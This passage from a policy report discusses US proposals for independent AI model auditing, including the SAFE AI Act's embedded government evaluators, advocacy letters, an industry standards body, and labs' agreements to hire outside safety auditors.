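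The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three federal bills but point out that most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. CAISI would need most of that time to recruit, and far more money than it has now. It would also need to move evaluators between companies regularly so that they did not become too friendly with the staff they worked beside every day.

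Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators in September for binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits. One signatory was FAR.AI, which builds tests for the EU AI Office and could be a candidate for a licence. The letter does not specify whether the auditors should be public or private, and its demands fit the SAFE AI Act, the clearinghouse and a strict version of Hadfield and Clark's market equally well.

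*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, using FINRA as his example. A single body would prevent regulators from competing to be the most lenient, but its independence would depend on who appointed its leaders and whether a public agency could overrule them.

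Meanwhile, the companies are about to start hiring their own auditors without any licensing system. In September, six of them signed a White House commitment that included independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December they agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the agreement as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

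Six large companies looking for auditors in the same month could quickly use up the supply of qualified evaluators. AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office may then receive fewer bids or pay higher prices, and more of their contractors will have an AI developer as their biggest customer. If Congress later passes an IVO law, many of the first licence applicants will probably be auditors the companies have already chosen.
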